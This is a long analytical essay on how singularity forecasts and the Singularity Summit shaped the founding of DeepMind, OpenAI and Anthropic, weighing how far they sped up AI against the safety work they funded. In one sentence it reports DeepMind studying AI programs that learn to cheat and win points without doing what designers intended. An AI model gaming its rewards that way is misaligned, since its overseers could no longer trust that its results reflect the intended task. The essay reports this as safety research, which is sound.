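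He expected neural network hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Doubling every eighteen months would give only six to ten times. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, if someone had the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, so AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

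Seventeen months earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than ideas from top people. Since then, researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, which he thought made it possible to run an experiment a hundred times larger in a similar time. He had seen new evidence, but he was also asking for money to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million in hardware. He believed OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware.

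His shorter-term predictions were too optimistic. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020.

Musk spoke to Brockman the next day. According to Brockman's notes, Musk told them to do what they needed to do about processors and said that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. The email was not the only reason, since Musk had already asked in June how to make sure computing power didn't hold them back. Still, this is the clearest record of a forecast helping to persuade someone to fund OpenAI. Musk had joined because of a warning and was already committed, and the forecast helped persuade him to spend more.

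### The warning turned on Musk

Musk then asked to own a majority of the shares in the proposed for-profit company and to be its chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected on the same grounds that had justified starting OpenAI. In September 2017 they wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

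They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. His closest colleagues were unsure of his motives in 2017, so outsiders reading the emails now should not be very confident about them.

Anyone who believes that careless or selfish people must not control AGI has a reason to seek control of it. Concern for safety and ordinary ambition can then lead to the same behaviour, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but in the negotiation he insisted on absolute control of the company.

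Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in March 2023. In 2026, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's lawsuit was "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle and now ran his own for-profit laboratory. Musk still described his projects as protection against AI. He testified that the aim of Neuralink, his brain implant company, was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

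### How Dario Amodei came to AI

Of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the clearest account of being influenced by Kurzweil. He told the venture capital firm a16z that AI had seemed like science fiction to him when he was a physics undergraduate. Near the end of his degree, he looked closely at the growth of computing power, read Kurzweil and felt that AI would make real progress. He was born in 1983, so this was probably around 2005, the year Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

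He did not go into AI then. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and Amodei switched his graduate studies at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025), based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and people who know him, traces much of his later life to this loss. Within four years, a new treatment took the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable.

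While studying tumour proteins at Stanford, Amodei came to think that biology was too complex for people to understand without hundreds or thousands of researchers. Then he noticed that machine learning was starting to work. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled thinking that AI had some things in common with the brain but might grow larger, learn biology and solve its problems. In November 2014, he joined the Chinese company Baidu to work on AI.

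Amodei took that job about nine years after Kurzweil's book came out. Legg went back to university within two years of reading Kurzweil, whereas Amodei waited until he saw results. The book may have made him more ready to notice them. He has described its influence only recently, and no document from the time confirms his account, but he has little reason to make up the influence of a writer whom many scientists don't take seriously.

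At Baidu, Amodei's team found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they used larger models, more data and more computing power. These trends, which researchers now call scaling laws, became the basis of his forecasts. Unlike Kurzweil's curves, which showed only how fast computers could calculate, scaling laws link computing power to how well a system performs on a test. Extending them to AGI is still speculative, because good test results don't guarantee general intelligence.

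Amodei, too, was discussing the dangers of superhuman AI before he joined Google, where Kantrowitz says he grew interested in safety. In his March 2015 essay on those dangers, Altman thanks "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)" for reading drafts. Amodei had started at Baidu, where he worked before Google, a few months earlier. The acknowledgment doesn't show that he agreed with the essay.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

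Musk invited Amodei to the dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI. Amodei was unsure about the new organisation and chose Google, but changed his mind and joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. He later led the development of GPT-3, a language model about 100 times as large as its predecessor, using more than half of OpenAI's computing power.

Amodei's group worried about safety because they expected the technology to succeed. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei, told Kantrowitz that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work. Clark said that anyone who assumes a system will be as smart as a person can't help worrying about safety. The same confidence made a new company seem feasible. Clark recalled that Anthropic's success felt inevitable to the people inside it because they had worked on scaling laws and "could see the path to the models getting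 good".

This time the warning was about OpenAI's leaders. Amodei told Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy, and that anyone working for people with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad". He left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Clark and several others. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model.

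Anthropic set out to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would put pressure on other companies to do the same, and publish most of what it learned. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It develops OpenAI's original reasoning by explaining how a company building AGI could make its competitors safer as well as beat them to it. It also gives Anthropic a reason to stay at the frontier, since competitors are unlikely to copy a company that has fallen behind.

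Some people at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to take control of the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei calls that an outrageous lie. Huang said this after Amodei called for limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China, so Huang had a grievance. Kantrowitz's account of the split relies on both sides' memories, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have an interest in how people remember it.

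Anthropic's early funders also had different reasons for investing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Kantrowitz that he had invested in Amodei more than in the concept, much as Nosek had backed Hassabis. Schmidt had essentially no data on revenue, market or product, and he expected "a very interesting research lab".

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before its collapse, invested a reported $500 million of FTX's money in Anthropic for a 13.56% stake. He was one of several early investors who belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Spectator calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind the movement. Amodei describes Bankman-Fried as optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, but saw enough red flags to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

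## How much sooner did AI advance because of this?

The speed-up is how much earlier AI reaches a given level than it would have without singularity forecasts or the Singularity Summit. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without them, so any estimate depends on guesses, some better supported by evidence than others.

Kurzweil's forecast drew Legg into AI, and the summit later led DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Without the summit, the founders would still have wanted to build AGI but would have needed another funder. Legg might have remained a software engineer without Kurzweil, and Hassabis would then have needed a different partner. Hassabis would probably have worked on AI in either case. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said he would have found some way to do the same work "in academia or wherever".

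### The case for a large speed-up

In 2010 hardly any investors would fund a company to build AGI. Hassabis recalls that Britain's few venture capitalists were "quite confused" by his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Tremendous (2026), an investor's blog, reports that almost everyone Hassabis approached said no. The blogger finds this reasonable, because DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no obvious way to get any.

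Even with Thiel's investment, DeepMind was running short of money before it had a result. Its first big project used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Hassabis says almost nobody had tried this on anything bigger than a toy problem. DeepMind's system had to learn Atari games from the screen's 20,000 pixels alone. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, it couldn't win a point at Pong, the simplest of the games. The founders were taking no salary, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. The system eventually won a point, and before long it was winning whole games.

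If the money had come a year later, the result would probably have come later too. DeepMind may also have brought people into AI who would otherwise have done something else. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis said that London had excellent graduates and little competition for them, so DeepMind could hire the best from universities across Europe.

DeepMind's Atari system helped persuade Page to buy the company, and Google's ownership of DeepMind then helped persuade Altman and Musk to start OpenAI. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). PC Gamer describes Hassabis as a huge theme of the emails and messages that the lawsuit made public.

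Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that people started the best AI companies because they were worried about AI safety. It says that founding OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind, and that most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in an early funding round came from effective altruists and rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. If DeepMind led to OpenAI and OpenAI led to Anthropic, one introduction in 2010 may have had very large effects.

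Each step in this argument is uncertain. Suppose DeepMind had an even chance of starting without the summit, OpenAI without DeepMind, and Anthropic without OpenAI. These odds are invented, but they would leave only a one in eight chance that Anthropic's existence depended on the summit.

### The case for a small speed-up

When DeepMind started, several groups were already making progress with neural networks, and they owed little to Kurzweil or the Singularity Institute. Hassabis told Fortune that "nobody was talking about AI" then, but it is more accurate to say that few people were talking about AGI.

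The breakthrough was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hinton and his students built in 2012. It relied on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history from the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) says deep learning needed far more data and computing power, both from outside AI research, before it could succeed.

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, began planning it in 2006, against conventional wisdom. Her team gathered pictures from the internet and paid gig workers to label them. When they finished in 2009, ImageNet was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image collection. Li started an annual competition in 2010, but for two years the best programs improved only slightly.

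The computing power came from graphics processors, chips made for drawing 3D images. Training a neural network takes many matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do in parallel. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a system that made its graphics processors easier to program for tasks besides graphics.

Hinton's group in Toronto combined the two. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, when he and two colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the connections, working backwards from the last layer to the first. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever believed that neural networks would improve with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky used a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom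 at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network.

In the 2012 competition, each program had five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to EC, a newsletter for engineers. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and that almost all did afterwards.

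Even if the Toronto group had failed, someone else would probably have succeeded soon. In 2011 DanNet, a network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland that also ran on graphics processors, had already won four image recognition contests. Its results had less effect because those contests used smaller collections of images, but another group could have moved on to ImageNet.

Google was also working on neural networks before it bought DeepMind. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Google Brain*, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, ran into Andrew Ng in a Google kitchen in early 2011. Ng told him about an internal neural network experiment, which Dean joined in the time Google allowed him for side projects. The experiment became Google Brain. Ng had sat on the AAAI panel that reported overall scepticism about a singularity. Dean's undergraduate thesis was about splitting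 neural network computations across many processors. Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, dates it to 1990, nine years before the book that Legg read.

By June 2012 the group had trained a network with more than a billion connections, when most networks in use had between one and ten million. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, describe training it across 16,000 processor cores and showing it images from YouTube for a week. The images were unlabelled, but one unit learned to respond to cats. The network also improved accuracy on a standard image test by 70% in relative terms. Dean and Ng planned to train larger networks and apply them to speech and language. They noted, as Kurzweil would have, that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, but they called the comparison very rough and did not use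 it to predict when AI would match the brain.

The one hire at Google that the Singularity Institute's staff pointed to in 2011 can't explain Google Brain.

Money also arrived quickly. When Hinton and his students auctioned their company in December 2012, it was a month old and had three employees and no products, according to Coinlive. But bidding started at $12 million and ended at $44 million. Two years earlier, investors had been reluctant to fund DeepMind because it had no products.

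Independent companies found it harder to get money. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes Hassabis as saying that before the 2014 sale he was "barely able to scrape together $10 million rounds". He thinks the very large investments that could have kept DeepMind independent became available about a year too late. So without Thiel, the same people might soon have found well-paid work on neural networks inside a large company, but might have waited years to run their own AGI company.

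### A rough calculation

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

Speed-up = chance that the project would have been delayed without the link × length of the delay × share of later progress that depended on the project

This calculation estimates how much the summit sped up AI through DeepMind, but the same method works for Kurzweil's influence on Legg. If a fifth of AI's later progress depended on DeepMind, delaying DeepMind by 18 months would have delayed AI by about a fifth of that, or 3.6 months. Multiplying this by the chance that DeepMind would have been delayed without the summit gives the expected delay to AI.

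The table works through two illustrations. All the inputs are invented, and serve only to show how far apart reasonable-sounding guesses can lead.

| Input (invented) | Small effect | Large effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the project would have been delayed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Length of the delay | 18 months | 36 months |
| Share of later progress that depended on it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Resulting speed-up | About 1 month | About 14 months |

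Each guess in the second column is less than three times its counterpart in the first, but the final answer is about 13 times as large. Someone who wants to conclude that the summit did great harm, or almost none, can do so without choosing an absurd number.

The share of later progress that depended on DeepMind affects the estimate most, because the evidence leaves it the most uncertain. In the larger illustration, cutting the chance of a delay to 0.3 reduces the speed-up from 14 months to about 5, and halving the length of the delay reduces it to about 7. But a sceptic could reasonably put the share at only 5%, which alone would reduce the speed-up to about six weeks.

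Fairly good evidence suggests that losing Thiel would have delayed DeepMind. Hassabis spent a year trying to meet him and had no alternative when the terms came, so the larger guess of 0.8 seems closer for the summit. But most of this evidence comes from Hassabis, who may have overstated his lack of options because it makes a better story. The chance is harder to judge for Kurzweil's book, because it depends on whether Legg would have found another way into AI and whether Hassabis could have managed without Legg.

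The auction of Hinton's company is the best evidence of how long the delay would have been. It took place 28 months after the summit, and by then any team with DeepMind's skills could have found a buyer. A delay much longer than three years is therefore unlikely, unless the project had to be an independent company. A delay also shrinks if latecomers can catch up by learning from published work. Anthropic started more than a decade after DeepMind and still caught up with it.

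Hassabis told his interviewer that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the figure combines DeepMind with two groups that didn't need the summit. One of his examples is the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* credits Shazeer, a Google engineer, with inventing or co-inventing it and most of the other main techniques that language models use.

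DeepMind's breakthroughs were in reinforcement learning, in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in predicting the shapes of proteins. But the fastest commercial progress since then has come from language models. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", and DeepMind fell behind for a time because it underestimated how much it would help to make models larger. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too, so DeepMind's early work may matter more than this suggests. Still, half seems too high for DeepMind alone. A fifth or less seems easier to defend, which would put its direct effect at no more than about six months, even with the larger guesses for the other two inputs.

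### Races between laboratories

Neither the chance nor the share can be more than 1, so the formula never gives a speed-up longer than the delay. DeepMind added its own research, but it also gave other people a reason to hurry, and the formula leaves out their extra work. Without that effect, the limit would be reasonable.

The main example is OpenAI, whose founders started it because they feared Google. Rivalry between AI companies later affected how quickly they released products. In Mallaby's account, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby five months later that "this is wartime".

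Suppose a race made the whole field move 10% faster for eight years. The field would do 8.8 years of work, a gain of nearly ten months. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that even a mild race could matter more than DeepMind's own research. To attribute those ten months to the summit, one would also need to show that nobody would have raced otherwise. The 2012 auction makes that doubtful, because Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind were bidding against one another for three people three years before OpenAI existed.

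The formula is also unreliable when one piece of progress can't happen without another. AlexNet depended on ImageNet, graphics processors and a way to train many-layered networks, and Hsu remarks that each needed the others. If any one had come two years late, the breakthrough might have too, whatever that piece's "share" of the progress. If several groups could have supplied the same piece, as with DanNet and AlexNet, losing one group might have delayed progress very little.

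A speed-up can also shrink over time, because computers keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone uses them for large neural networks. If researchers had discovered several years later that larger language models work better, they would have had more powerful chips and could have gone through the next stages faster. A laboratory that brought AI forward by a year in 2020 may therefore bring AGI forward by much less than a year.

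### Does talk of doom speed AI up?

Some people blame those who warn about AI for much of its acceleration. The best-known example is Altman's post crediting Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes the accusation from outside the industry, calling people who warn of human extinction some of its biggest champions.

The accusation is plausible because a warning that a machine could overpower humanity also implies that the machine would be extremely powerful. Musk heard such a warning from Hassabis over lunch and bought a stake in DeepMind. The people giving the warnings were a tiny part of AI research, but in 2010 they were a large share of the few who took AGI seriously, so they were well placed to influence the first AGI companies. The clearest case is Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel. Some critics add that people who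 think hard about how advanced AI might develop end up writing a plan that others can follow.

The usual reply is that market forces would have produced the same result. If a technology can earn enormous profits, someone will build it. People did not need Yudkowsky to introduce them to the idea of thinking machines, because they knew about the Turing test and robots in films and had watched Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Once larger neural networks started to give better translations and search results, companies had a reason to make them larger still. On this view, Yudkowsky only helped founders and funders meet slightly sooner. People who hold it tend to guess that the effect was modest. One estimate is that AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others like them had never written about it.

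This reply is much better at explaining why AI would have advanced eventually than at explaining when. Companies sometimes neglect technologies that later prove valuable, and defenders of the accusation point to the decades when investment in solar power dried up. A firm that saw language models only as a way to answer customers' emails might have had little reason to spend heavily on a model many times larger.

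Google's researchers published the Transformer, and Dean told Hinton in 2025 that the company did not regret it. Google also had more money than any start-up, yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Someone who blames the warnings for speeding up AI can say that it took a company founded to build AGI to see what the design could do. But the design came from an ordinary commercial laboratory, which published it for any company to use, so others can credit the market instead.

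The accusation that singularity forecasts sped up AI is strongest for OpenAI's work on language models, because its founders gave AGI as the reason they needed so much computing power. It is weaker for deep learning as a whole, which succeeded in 2012 without help from people worried about AI. A speed-up of several months to about a year by the early 2020s would fit this history, with most of it coming through OpenAI rather than DeepMind. But if Google or Microsoft would have trained similar models within months anyway, the speed-up could be close to zero.

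## Did the gains for safety make up for the speed-up?

The forecasts and summits that may have brought AI forward by some months also brought people and money to safety work, meaning research, funding and policy aimed at preventing harm from advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn contributed to both AI development and safety work. He was sceptical about the danger until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours at San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

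Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both study threats to humanity's survival, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. Fortune (2020) reports that he gave money to MIRI and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Fortune also calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and ultimately put in no money.

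### The first safety grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and Musk promised it $10 million afterwards. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to spend $6 million of the gift on a first round of proposals. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000.

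More than 300 groups applied. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*), an average of about $190,000 each. Carrier Management (2015) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first to go into managing it wisely. He overstated this, since Thiel and others had funded the Singularity Institute for years. But the Singularity Institute had worked mostly outside universities, and the new grants reached established ones such as Carnegie Mellon.

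Some of the money paid for more forecasting. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reports that her forecasting project received a $49,310 grant. With a smaller grant from Oxford, this was enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016.

Some of the same donors also paid for companies that build AI, often on a larger scale:

| Donor | Safety work | Companies building AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
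| Thiel | $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, perhaps including matching funds | About $2.25 million to DeepMind in 2010, with his firm |
| Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | At least $38 million to OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.2 million to the 2015 grants | $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 |

The table leaves out Open Philanthropy's other safety grants. Open Philanthropy also hoped to make OpenAI safer, and Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board. Even so, the figures suggest how a worried donor could end up paying mainly for AI development. A research field with few researchers can't spend tens of millions of dollars as quickly as a company can.

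### Safety research inside DeepMind

Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety since its early days, according to TIME. His team tries to ensure that powerful AI systems will do what their makers intend and won't develop harmful goals of their own. Meyer (2017) reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games* that DeepMind was using games to find out whether AI systems can learn to cheat. A program that wins points without doing what its designers wanted is a harmless, small-scale example of the problem.

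It's hard to tell how much this team has achieved. Legg told TIME in 2023 that DeepMind's safety methods for Gemini, its largest model, were much the same as other companies'. He expected to need more interesting methods after another generation or two of models. He also encouraged enthusiasm as well as caution, having started a group for employees who were passionate about AGI. It had about 600 members, a quarter of the staff.

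The Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which has worked on the problem longest, has become more pessimistic. According to MIRI (2025), its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then turned to warning the public that the race to build such systems was heading for disaster.

### What became of the conditions of sale

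When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they secured a ban on military use and an ethics board with control of any AGI. 9to5Google, drawing on Hodson's investigation, reports that the contract behind the board was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and that it prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own.

The public learned little about the ethics board. Three years after the sale, Google had not named the board's members, and the Guardian published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised* (2017).

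DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX and invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both later backed OpenAI. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis's anger, in which the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him". In their emails, OpenAI's founders gave fear of Google as their reason for starting it, so the meeting was probably not the only cause. But the safety board may have helped to create DeepMind's main rival.

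Mallaby recounts in Executive Functions' *The many challenges of AI safety* that Hassabis campaigned secretly for independent oversight between 2016 and 2019, an effort known as Project Mario. DeepMind's managers proposed separating part of the company from Google or adopting a legal structure that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Neither option made financial sense because Google was still covering DeepMind's losses. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

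Google's promise not to put DeepMind's technology to military use lasted longer. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. But in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles. By late April 2026, Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

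*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes Google's deal with the Pentagon. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal after sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military use. He has a grievance, but he relies largely on public documents and press reports. As reported, the contract says that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner also notes, in Google's favour, that it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review.

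Hassabis denies that he compromised. He says that the world has become much more dangerous, that nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google's principle was always to make sure the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis is less confident about his record as a whole. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

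So the safety conditions gave DeepMind's founders a few years of influence, but no lasting control.

### Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI

Yudkowsky thinks the harm far outweighs the good. By 2021 he was writing that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us* that Yudkowsky concluded on the day of the launch that humanity probably wouldn't survive.

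The argument for this is that competition made it harder to slow down for safety. Before 2015, people who feared AI could hope that the best researchers would join a single project, as Hassabis wanted. If that project was far ahead, it could slow down near the end and spend the time on safety. Once a serious rival existed, slowing down would mean losing.

Events at Google in 2022 support part of this argument. Google had working chatbots but held them back because it feared their false statements would damage its reputation for reliable information. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Google had to respond. Without OpenAI, the public would probably have got chatbots later, and Google might have faced less pressure to hurry.

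But the single project may never have been possible, since large companies had already competed to hire Hinton's group in 2012. Even Google kept Google Brain separate from DeepMind until 2023. Without OpenAI, several rich companies would still have been competing, though perhaps with AGI as a less open goal. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on how much worse OpenAI made a competition that had already started, and nobody has measured that.

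Some people think OpenAI may even have helped safety. A commenter in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that OpenAI had much less money than DeepMind. If making language models larger is enough to produce AGI, and DeepMind had discovered this first, it could have scaled up its models faster than OpenAI could, leaving people less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. This argument holds only if DeepMind would have made the discovery at about the same time, which is doubtful because its leaders looked down on OpenAI's approach.

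### Are worried builders better builders?

Others defend the founders by arguing that someone was going to build AGI anyway, and that a company whose leaders take the danger seriously is better than a hedge fund or an ordinary technology company that has never thought about it. People who accept this argument credit Yudkowsky with improving the outcome, because he influenced who took the lead in developing AGI.

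The argument has a weakness that its supporters couldn't easily have foreseen. DeepMind belongs to Google, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's money and computers, though the worried founders were supposed to be better than companies like these. AGI research costs so much that a founder's concern may matter less than who pays for the computers.

A founder's concern can also change. In 2015 Altman warned of human extinction. By 2021 he was saying that OpenAI aimed more at making a good event happen than at preventing a bad one, and that he spent most of his time on the good one. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but people who had supported OpenAI because of his earlier fears were no longer getting the work they had meant to support.

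The Pentagon's demands tested three companies in 2026. According to Turner, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its existing contract. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other customers. Anthropic sued. On the day of the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI announced a deal that it said kept the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Google signed a deal two months later, on terms Turner considers weaker still.

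Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a founder's concern can affect what a company does even when acting on it is expensive. But it is only one case, and it concerned weapons and surveillance. It doesn't show that Anthropic would stop building a more powerful model if it doubted the model was safe.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to bring in the evaluators whatever others did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone. An executive who had never worried about AI would probably not have written the essay, so Amodei's early concern seems to have lasted, but he was asking for a way out of a race that his own company had joined.

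The better-builders argument therefore works only if worried founders do more to make AI safe than to speed up the race. Anthropic publishes safety research and has supported government oversight, which other companies might copy, but it also gives OpenAI and Google another strong competitor. Yudkowsky thinks the differences between AI companies are far too small to matter. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's management is "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that the law should treat all of them the same. If he is right that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with today's methods will lose control of it, being more careful than rivals makes no difference.

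### Why Tallinn paid for what he feared

Tallinn has given the clearest account of why the dangers of AI might lead someone to invest in it. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023. He has also said he wanted a voice inside the companies.

This strategy works best when a company has plenty of willing investors, because a worried investor then replaces an indifferent one and the company raises the same amount either way. If other investors are scarce, the worried investor's money is extra and helps the company build AI sooner. Investors were scarce in DeepMind's early years, so Tallinn's money probably displaced little other investment. His stake of about 1% gave him limited power, although he did sit on the board.

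After Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also thought, "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up development. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI.

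By 2023 Tallinn had decided that "Plan A failed". That year the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded didn't sign it. Jack Clark said Anthropic has a policy of not signing petitions. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he started xAI. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more careful than its competitors, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing this work. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

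Another interviewer asked Tallinn whether he tells Amodei to stop, and he said he doesn't try because it wouldn't work. In 2026 he was still warning on the podcast Manifold about AI that can maintain and improve itself and no longer needs people.

Tallinn's judgment deserves more weight than most because he is criticising his own strategy, which he has a financial interest in defending. But he can't know what Anthropic and DeepMind would have done with other investors.

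### What a few months are worth

Even someone who knew the exact speed-up would need to estimate how much safety work it prevented. Suppose AGI arrives six months sooner, and 1,000 people would have worked on safety during those months. The speed-up prevents 500 researcher-years of safety work. If the same books and meetings persuaded 100 extra people to work on safety for ten years each, they added 1,000 researcher-years, twice the loss.

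These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. Work done just before AGI may be worth more, because researchers can study systems that closely resemble it. If that work is worth twice as much, the loss rises to 1,000. If half of the 100 recruits would have gone into safety work anyway, the gain falls to 500. Some safety work also speeds AI up, since a model that reliably does what people ask is a better product.

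The answer also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Legg is optimistic, and told TIME in 2023 that he and others had a 70% chance of solving it by 2028. He thought later research had already dealt with many of the difficulties that worried early researchers, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account. Someone who agrees with him would see little harm in losing a few months.

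But Legg also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the two forecasts were independent, there would be a 15% chance that AGI arrives by then with the safety problem unsolved. They probably aren't independent, because the same advances could help with both, and a company might not release an AGI it couldn't control. Even so, Legg's numbers imply a considerable risk, which extra months would reduce. In the same article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls Americans about AI, argued that risks this large justify halting development.

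Thiel has said less about whether his early support for DeepMind and the Singularity Institute did any good. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a partial transcript of a podcast from August 2024, describes him as a leading proponent of the idea that technological progress has stagnated. In 2009 he feared that the singularity would take too long. By that standard, bringing AGI forward by a few months was a benefit, not a harm that the safety work had to make up for.

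## Do today's AI forecasters run the same risk?

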